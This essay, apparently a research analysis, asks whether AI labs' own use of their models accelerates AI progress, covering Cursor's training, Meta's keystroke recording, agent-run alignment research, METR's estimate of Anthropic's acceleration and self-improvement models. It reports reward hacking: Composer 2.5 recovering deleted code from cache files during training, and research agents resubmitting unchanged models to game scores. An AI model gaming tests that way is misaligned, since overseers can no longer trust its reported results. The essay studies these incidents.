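GitHub had a related problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how much of the accepted code remains in the final version.

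Simulated training has produced other faults. During training, Composer 2 began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal. Cursor responds to habits like these with extra rewards and penalties. For Composer 2.5, it created tasks by deleting a feature from a working codebase and asking the model to rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, and another time reconstructed a missing interface from compiled Java code. Cursor caught both with AI monitoring tools. These shortcuts taught the model to find the answer instead of writing the feature, though a human engineer might reasonably use them at work.

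Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 to avoid specific mistakes within a session. A session can include hundreds of tool calls, so one wrong call barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of available tools, and sees how the hint changes the model's likely next step. It then trains the model to take the improved step without the hint. The method could suit staff complaints, which usually concern a particular moment in a session, but Cursor doesn't say where its hints come from.

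### Whose use trains the models

Only part of this process is an internal feedback loop. CursorBench comes from the company's engineers. Cursor also used its private codebase to help choose a base model for Composer 2, measuring how well three open models could predict the code. DeepSeek V3.2 did best, but Cursor chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for its overall performance and efficiency.

The live training uses responses from everyone on the product. Cursor doesn't separate its staff from its customers, but with 400 million Tab requests a day, staff must be a tiny minority. The training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens from Cursor users, also without separating staff from customers. The improvements in Tab and Composer are therefore evidence that use can improve a model, but very little evidence that staff use does. A company with many customers could get the same benefit even if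 its engineers never used the product.

Cursor's staff used earlier models to prepare training for Grok 4.5. Engineers specified a problem and a way to check the solution, then large groups of agents built and tested an RL environment for it. Cursor claims some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. It doesn't say how much the environments improved the model.

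### Meta's recordings of office work

Meta has tried to collect training data from its employees directly. In April 2026 it began installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The software, called the Model Capability Initiative, also takes occasional snapshots of the screen. According to an internal memo, the recordings would help models with actions they perform poorly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, confirmed to Reuters that Meta would use the data for training, and said it would not use the data to assess performance.

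The software covers approved work applications, including Gmail and programming tools. Entrepreneur's *'This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable'* reports that in the most popular comment under the internal announcement, an employee asked how to opt out, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that nobody could on a work laptop. Meta was also about to lay off 10% of its workforce, so employees had reason to wonder whether they were training their replacements.

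More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the recordings. In June, Meta let staff pause them for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and cited in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Later that month, Meta paused the whole programme because the collected data had become visible across the company (*Meta hits pause on AI training project*, TechSpot, 2026). *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that nobody knew how long the pause would last.

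Unlike Cursor's live training, Meta's programme relies entirely on its own employees. It also records work other than coding, which could help agents with other office tasks. But Meta has not reported that the recordings have improved any model. The dispute also shows a drawback of collecting data this way, because people who can pause the software will probably do so during sensitive work, and those who can't may resent it.

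### What the largest laboratories keep private

Anthropic has built a test from its researchers' sessions, and OpenAI has retrained a model after its staff encountered failures. Neither has published what share of staff sessions it uses for training, how it selects them, how soon they affect a model, or how much they improve it. Google measured the effect of about 400 corrections from its engineers, but only on an internal tool.

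Cursor's Tab developers wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and gave users a new model only every few months. The developers gave no evidence about any particular laboratory, and a company could retrain experimental models much more often than it releases them. A laboratory could measure how much its staff's sessions contribute to a model's performance by training two otherwise identical models, one with those sessions and one without, and comparing them on work neither had seen.

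## Whether models improve most at the laboratories' own tasks

If models get better because laboratory staff use them, they should improve fastest at the work staff do with them, such as writing research code, running experiments and finding out why a training run failed. They should improve more slowly at comparable work that staff don't do.

Testing whether models improve most at the laboratories' own tasks requires comparing those tasks with similar ones elsewhere. Debugging a training run and organising a conference differ in many ways besides who does them, so faster progress on debugging would prove little. A fairer comparison would be between Dana's script, which silently dropped 40 of 1,000 files, and a bank's program that could drop 40 of 1,000 payments in the same way. Both faults involve code and logs and might take an engineer a day to find, and a computer can check both repairs.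 If the internal feedback loop has a special effect, agents should get better at finding Dana's fault sooner than at finding the bank's.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cursor don't appear to have published a comparison like this, so the evidence is indirect.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Main users | Who can change the model | Time from use to change | Best evidence that use improved a model |
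| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code at Anthropic | Staff first, then customers | Anthropic's training teams | Days to weeks for the tool, unpublished for the model | Testimony from the tool's developers |
| OpenAI's long-running model | A limited group of staff | OpenAI's training teams | Unpublished | OpenAI retrained the model after staff met failures, but gave no figures |
| Google's Transform Code | Google's engineers | The team behind the tool | Unpublished | Training on about 400 corrections came with 63% acceptance, against 55% without them |
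| Google's AlphaEvolve | Engineers who can write an automatic score | Google's Gemini teams | Months | A faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Cursor's Composer | Mostly customers | Cursor's training team | About five hours | Edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code |

Transform Code fits the claim best, because engineers' corrections made a model better at those engineers' own work. Google didn't report whether the model also got better at working on other companies' code. It may have, since a model that learns not to delete unfinished code is more useful to any programmer.

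Cursor has the fastest feedback loop, but that loop relies mainly on customers' responses, so it should improve models most at the tasks customers do. Cursor's model also shows little advantage on the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, where Claude Opus 5.5 does far better than Cursor's much cheaper Composer 2.5.

On the other side, OpenAI staff report anecdotally that coding agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Public code contains few examples of such systems, so the loop should help most here. But an agent can also learn about an unfamiliar system by reading its code and logs, so it might do just as well at a bank that gave it the same access.

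### Research with a score to improve

Research projects run by agents offer another way to test the claim, since research is what laboratories do. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In the experiment, a weak model acts as teacher to a stronger one, standing in for people who may one day have to supervise models smarter than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

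(strong model's result after the weak teacher's training − weak teacher's result) / (strong model's best possible result − weak teacher's result)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80%, a score of 0.23 means 64.6% and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a total of 800 agent-hours. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum, and a separate server scored each attempt. The agents reached 0.97 for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

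The agents' methods did not transfer reliably to other tasks. The best method, which had worked on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way, so a later attempt might work. The project is evidence that agents can search quickly for a better score, but it does not show that their research improved a Claude model.

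In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false belief. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

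The agents' score was the geometric mean of their improvements on several benchmarks, so a method that improved results on two benchmarks and left the third unchanged got zero. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores overstates the method's true performance. If 150 methods all had a true score of 40% and the test had a standard error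 of 5 points, the highest score would be about 53%. Among 1,601 methods, the researchers caught 39 cases of cheating, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

One part of the August study comes close to a model building its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version reached an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples, but it was working directly to raise the score on the test used for both versions. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

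The August agents did well at work that laboratory staff do, but published papers and a reliable score may have been enough for that, with little contribution from staff using the models. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on the same published technique. When the researchers removed the initial literature review, the sycophancy score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each condition only once. Starting the agents from experienced researchers' ideas didn't help.

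### Research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions whose answers no program can score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper on each question without seeing the original. It had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, a separate budget for chips and full internet access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

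They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone well, though. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, which was in the software around the model. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

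The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When an AI reviewer rejected their drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

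A second run on the data question, with OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol in Codex, had most of the same problems. It did find a realistic dataset but used up its budget in just over two days. Models from two companies failed in similar ways, although staff at both companies use agents heavily.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent far more than six days on the research. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. More capable models have appeared since, and one of them might pass.

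Even so, the August study and the Kirgis test are useful to compare because both used Claude Opus 4.8. The model was good at improving scores but poor at deciding which hypotheses deserved a proper test, although laboratory staff do both. The setups also differed, since the August agents worked in teams and could build on one another's results. But if laboratory staff doing a task every day were enough to make models good at it, the gap should be smaller.

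An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers supports the same conclusion. A similar agent, running Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone app by itself. Agents can evidently finish engineering projects that have little to do with AI research, but they fail at some open-ended AI research.

### Progress on work that staff don't do

Models have also improved quickly in fields on which laboratory engineers spend little time. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI, which maintains the set, later corrected faulty problems and in September 2026 declared it saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best models. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its overall index for the same reason. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that models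 now saturate within months tests whose designers expected them to stay hard for years.

Models have improved similarly on tests closer to laboratory work. According to Anthropic, they went from low single digits to saturation in two years on SWE-bench's bug-fixing tasks. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published research from its code and data, they went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. They reached saturation on FrontierMath Tier 4 in about fourteen months.

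These times don't show that mathematics improved faster, because percentages on different tests aren't on a common scale. A modest improvement in a model can raise its score from 5% to 95% on a test whose problems are all about equally hard, but the same rise takes a much larger improvement on a test with a wide range of difficulty. The figures do rule out the simplest version of the claim, that models improve quickly at laboratory work and slowly at everything else.

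Planning is harder to interpret. Laboratory staff choose problems and set priorities every day, yet Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what agents write. Planning is a clear counterexample if the loop improves models at the work staff do, but not if it improves them at the work staff delegate, because staff rarely delegate planning and so produce few records of a model planning badly.

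The version about delegated work is more plausible but harder to test. People delegate what a model already does fairly well, so heavy use and rapid improvement will go together even if the use doesn't cause the improvement. For example, an agent that becomes good at monitoring training runs will get more runs to monitor. Someone looking at the records later couldn't tell whether the use or the skill increased first.

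### Other reasons for the same pattern

AI developers can train models on an enormous amount of public code, which helps explain why models became useful to programmers so early. Training on this code would help models with phone apps and bank software as much as with research code. It explains recent progress less well, because most of the code already existed when models were much worse at using it.

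Whether a task can be scored automatically explains more about where models improve than whether it is one of the laboratories' own. Mathematics, the alignment benchmarks and AlphaEvolve's faster kernels can all be scored automatically. Planning is harder to score this way, so progress there should lag. Anthropic chose the April problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and in its technical report on the project, it predicts that designing good tests will become the main bottleneck in alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that some alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so both people and agents may overlook errors and wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

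A score doesn't guarantee improvement, though. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but got no better. The models were learning only from their notes, and training, which changes the model itself, might have worked.

Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 12% of the computing Anthropic used for AI-driven R&D, compared with about 6% of the computing it used for all AI R&D. That is a larger share of the AI-driven work than one might expect if vague work resists automation. It could still fit the scoring explanation if agents mostly did the parts of safety research that benchmarks can score, like the work in the August study.

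Deliberate training is the hardest explanation to separate from the loop, because a laboratory that wants an automated researcher may ask its staff what to train on. Developers can also deliberately limit a model's ability to do frontier AI R&D, as Anthropic did with its Fable 5 model, according to Kirgis and colleagues. An outsider who tests only public models could therefore miss an effect that exists inside the company.

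Customer demand gives developers another reason to improve their models at coding. Anthropic's data show that people use Claude mainly for a limited range of tasks, most of them related to coding. A company following that demand would probably improve its models at business software and websites at least as quickly as at repairing training clusters. Anthropic's study of Claude Code users fits this explanation better than the idea that models improve most at the laboratories' own tasks. Anthropic estimates that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026, with increases in almost every kind of work. It estimated value by comparing tasks with freelance job adverts, so part of the increase may come from users trying more ambitious projects.

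Automatic scoring seems to be the best single explanation for which tasks models do well. Staff use could also contribute, for example if staff turn a fault like Dana's into a task with a reliable check, but how much it contributes is unknown.

### A test with matched tasks

Two laboratories and an outside company could measure whether models improve most at the laboratories' own tasks. Laboratory A would collect tasks from its private codebase, and the outside company would supply tasks of the same kind. Epoch AI's task list would help match them. For instance, it has a category for keeping the systems that serve a model to users fast and reliable, and engineers at a payments company do much the same for its servers. To make the two sets equally hard, engineers who don't know the study's purpose could estimate how long each task takes.

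Both laboratories would then run an older and a newer model on all the tasks. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Laboratory A's tasks | Matched outside tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory A's models | 40% to 70% | 40% to 60% |
| Laboratory B's models | 40% to 62% | 40% to 60% |

Laboratory A's models gained 10 points more on its own tasks than on the outside tasks. Laboratory B's models gained 2 points more on Laboratory A's tasks than on the outside tasks, although nobody at Laboratory B works on Laboratory A's codebase. Those 2 points presumably reflect something about the tasks, such as easier scoring. The other 8 points are the extra gain Laboratory A's models made on their own laboratory's tasks. Public code, automatic scoring and customer demand should help both laboratories' models, so they probably explain little of that extra gain.

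An 8-point difference is hard to measure. If each of the eight success rates came from a separate sample, each sample would need about 1,250 tasks to reduce the margin of error to 8 points. Using the same tasks for every model would reduce the number of tasks needed. The tasks would also have to be newer than the models' training data. Otherwise Laboratory A's model might have been trained on the answers, as Grok 4.5 may have been with CursorBench.

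A home advantage could still come from deliberate training on the company's code rather than on staff sessions. Running the tasks on a version of the newer model trained without those sessions would test this. If the 8 points disappeared, the sessions were responsible. If they remained, staff use might still have contributed, because staff complaints could have led the company to train on something else.

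The test would also need tasks that a program can't score, because staff spend much of their time on them. It could use reviewers as the Kirgis test did, but they would grade human and AI proposals without knowing which was which. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies run randomised comparisons of people and AI, and track the automation of safety research separately from that of capabilities research. The same measurements could be used to compare a laboratory's own work with matched work elsewhere.

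Most outsiders can't run this test because they lack access to the laboratories' private code and unreleased models. But Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could run Anthropic's part of the test if another laboratory agreed to test its own models on the same tasks.

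## Whether faster work has sped up AI progress

A laboratory's models improve sooner only if its extra code becomes finished software, the software supports more or better experiments, and some of those experiments lead to a better model. Part of the gain can disappear at each step. Researchers have measured the early steps mainly among ordinary software developers, who use coding agents but don't train them.

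### From code to finished software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and set no limits on their use. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

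AI may not explain all of that rise. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI made output 1.46 times as high at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. Two other methods, which compare each adopter only with people who hadn't started yet, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods miss part of an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

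The engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. Between July 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold, but monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer.

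Anthropic's engineers merged 67% more pull requests when they adopted Claude Code. A customer that couldn't retrain the model got a similar gain, so Anthropic's gain is weak evidence on whether the internal feedback loop gives a developer a special advantage.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Code completion raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

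Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to work that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero the two are like left and right shoes. If AI work *A* and human work *H* start at 1 and count equally, the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is

output = (0.5 × *A*^−3 + 0.5 × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

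With 2.8 times as much AI work and the same human work, output rises to 1.24 times its original level. Unlimited AI work would raise it to only 1.26 times. If the elasticity were 1, as in Redwood Research's formula for labour and computing power, 2.8 times as much AI work would raise output to 1.67 times. The example assumes that AI and human work have equal weights, but it shows how nearly tripling one kind of work can add little to the final product.

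The flat app usage is the least relevant of these results for an AI laboratory, because new apps compete for users' limited time, while a script for testing a training method is useful even if only one team runs it. The 30% rise in releases is a better comparison, because a laboratory also has to turn scattered code changes into something that works.

### Who reads the extra code

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

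Suppose the company used to handle 100 pull requests in a given period, and nobody but the author read 11 of them. At the new rates it would handle 310, and 99 would get no human review. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But an unnoticed fault doesn't lead to a reversal, and code can become harder to maintain without failing immediately.

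AI developers' public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 repositories from 224 organisations. Humans consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably those who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, though only to 40% in repositories that were active throughout.

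Merged code per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold, so it is unsurprising that human review became a bottleneck there. Someone who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need eight hours to read it all at the same pace. Anthropic can have people read less, read faster or leave more of the reading to Claude.

Less human review could be worthwhile if automated reviewers catch most of the important faults, but it could also cancel out the time saved. For example, if an agent saves a researcher a day on a training script but nobody notices that the script drops 40 files, the laboratory may lose weeks of computing.

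### Waiting for experiments

Code still has to run after it is written and reviewed, which limits how much faster coding can speed up research. Suppose a researcher needs a day to write an experiment that takes a week to run on the available chips. If an agent writes it in ten minutes, she gets the result in about seven days instead of eight, which is only about 1.14 times as fast. She can prepare other experiments while she waits, but those also need time on the chips.

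Experiments use a large part of a laboratory's computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its R&D computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Agents now compete with experiments for the same chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of research computing it used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but it may no longer be small.

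Agents can also help developers get more research out of the same chips. They can find a fault before a run starts, stop a failing run early, or speed up the code, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini. Nobody knows how much this can make up for a shortage of chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive.

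### The public record since 2024

If AI has greatly accelerated research across the industry, the best models should be improving faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most convenient measure because it combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, to roughly 15 points a year. Coding agents were not yet widely used then, so they can't have caused most of that change.

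Epoch AI's index has since risen at about the same rate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. Over the same period, staff at AI labs went from using agents for parts of their work to having them write most of their code.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that AI building AI has drastically sped up progress. The technology writer Ramez Naam replied that the rate of progress has not kept climbing. The public index fits Naam's claim better. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged in May 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

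In June, Marcus went further in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, arguing that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control and that general intelligence will need new ideas. The first point was a fair criticism of much of the evidence at the time, but METR published its findings from inside Anthropic five months later. Even if the second is right, models could still be improving quickly now, before existing methods reach their limits.

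### How Anthropic tests for a doubling

In July 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross its safety policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI, such as a doubling of the pace. On 22 September, it said in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its own data showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how quickly it develops models.

Anthropic first has to find out whether its models are improving faster, which it measures with the AECI, its own version of the ECI. It can fit one line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then compare the slopes. If its models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, they are improving 1.9 times as fast. The company then has to decide whether the change will last and how much of it AI caused, and it can't determine either from the slopes.

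A slope based on a few models is also sensitive to an error in any one score. If the latest model in this example scored three points too high by chance, the true gain would be 16 points and the acceleration 1.6-fold. This is a good reason to require a sustained change, but Anthropic could then recognise a real doubling only some time after it began.

Still, a measured slope is better evidence than the small staff survey behind Anthropic's February judgement, because it doesn't depend on how people interpret a question. Anthropic had relied on the survey because its models had saturated most of the automated tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

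METR (2026) also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. It asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's R&D, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a limited-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Such tasks can show what a model might contribute, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast the company's research has progressed.

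### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

METR published a more thorough investigation on 5 November 2026, after studying internal data and interviewing staff for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, AECI scores have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

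Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from Anthropic increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considers that number very uncertain.

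If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.72 times the old rate, which is short of a doubling even though the total is close to two. The same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's wider range. Anthropic's September statement and METR's estimate can therefore both be right, but METR's estimate leaves a real possibility that Anthropic had reached a doubling due to AI by October.

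METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks faster work has sped up AI progress. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she says the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seems to have been crossed already, judging by METR's report and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much, ETV Bharat reports.

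Part of the difference comes from which models are in the data. METR saw scores for unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. A system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7-fold, and according to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Thezvi notes that from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its rate otherwise stayed the same.

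Unreleased models also help to reconcile METR's result with the steady public ECI. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with the leading developer, in which case its pace may have risen without the industry's pace rising. Suppose the leading developer's best model goes from 150 to 165 in a year, and a rival's goes from 140 to 165. The rival has gained 25 points, but the best available model has gained only 15.

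Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considers these quick answers very weak evidence. By Redwood Research's conversion, AI-driven progress at 1.72 times the old rate would correspond to a labour acceleration of just under four, far below 12 but well above the 1.55 that Redwood's author had guessed in April.

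The acceleration itself could also be smaller than it looks. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where models may be improving faster than elsewhere, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period. If the normal rate were 13 points a year instead of 10, a gain of 19 points would be only 1.46 times the normal rate. But METR also warns that automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. It found no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and has no confidence in this conclusion.

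### When the loop sustains itself

AI could double the pace of progress without causing a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if capabilities keep improving at an increasing rate even when developers add no people or chips. Two of the nine researchers, including the lead author, work at METR, but the group published its model in September, before METR's report on Anthropic.

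In their model, more capable AI adds to research effort, which produces more efficient algorithms, which make AI more capable. The acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient for each 1% increase in research effort. The researchers estimate from past growth that *r* is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency tripled each year while research effort also roughly tripled. The last term, *c*, measures how much a model improves when algorithms become more efficient. On past data it is about 6.5, so making algorithms 1% more efficient adds 0.065 ECI points.

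The remaining term, *e*, is the extra research effort that one more ECI point brings. The product exceeds 1 only if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

The researchers estimate *e* from the period since Claude Code's release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out at the same time as Claude Code, when studies hadn't clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic's poll was right and staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The table compares this with other estimates.

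| Productivity gain over 16 points | Extra research effort per point | Points that one extra point adds in the next round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55x (Redwood Research's guess) | 3% | 0.18 |
| 2x (top of the value range in METR's survey) | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4x (Anthropic's March poll) | 9% | 0.56 |
| 11.7x (needed to meet the condition) | 15% | 1 |

At 9%, one extra point leads to another 0.56 of a point, then 0.32, then 0.18, and so on. These additions total about 1.3 points before they die out. The loop can therefore more than double the effect of an improvement without sustaining itself, so METR's finding of a rough doubling doesn't contradict the model.

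Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true return was probably below 9%. Staff also account for only part of research effort, since chips matter too. But the condition depends on uncertain inputs. In one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, *r* would be about 2.1 and the condition would fall to about 7%, so a 9% return would be enough.

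The return may also be rising. The twelvefold gain that staff reported in October would be close to the requirement if it came over 16 points. But the newest internal models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, and over 20 points the same gain would be only about 12% per point. If staff became twice as productive between Mythos 5 and the latest model, that gain would meet the requirement unless the latest model scores more than about 4.5 points higher. Both calculations rely on taking the polls literally, though, and METR gives the polls almost no weight. The conclusion that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself is reasonable for the period since Claude Code's release but less certain for the latest models.

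Cunningham and colleagues also describe a possible "growth spurt", in which a loop starts strongly and then stalls. This could happen if AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on. If a kernel already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency on the chips, for example, AI can at most double its speed. A year of fast progress at Anthropic could be a growth spurt, especially if agents have mainly made improvements that are easy to check.

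The capabilities that let models speed up AI research could also be narrow. A model might become excellent at making training more efficient, and so help build better versions of itself, without getting much better at medicine or management. A benchmark index of checkable tasks would then rise quickly but be a poor measure of progress in other areas.

### What a steady trend can hide

AI could be speeding up research even though the public ECI has risen steadily, because research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. For example, if progress would have slowed from 15 points a year to 12 without AI, and AI made it 1.25 times as fast, the index would still rise by 15 points a year.

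The estimates behind *r* support the same point. Research effort had to triple every year for algorithmic efficiency to keep tripling. A laboratory that only doubled its staff and chips could keep up that pace if AI made them 1.5 times as productive. AI would then contribute a large part of the growth in effort without changing the trend.

Growth in computing power makes both steady and accelerating trends hard to interpret. The computing used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. By the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use, this growth adds 9 to 10.5 ECI points a year, and a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 7. The total of 16 to 18 is close to the observed rate, and more than half of it comes from computing power. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the index would rise only about 1.4 times as fast, and a modest slowdown in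 the growth of computing could hide much of that increase.

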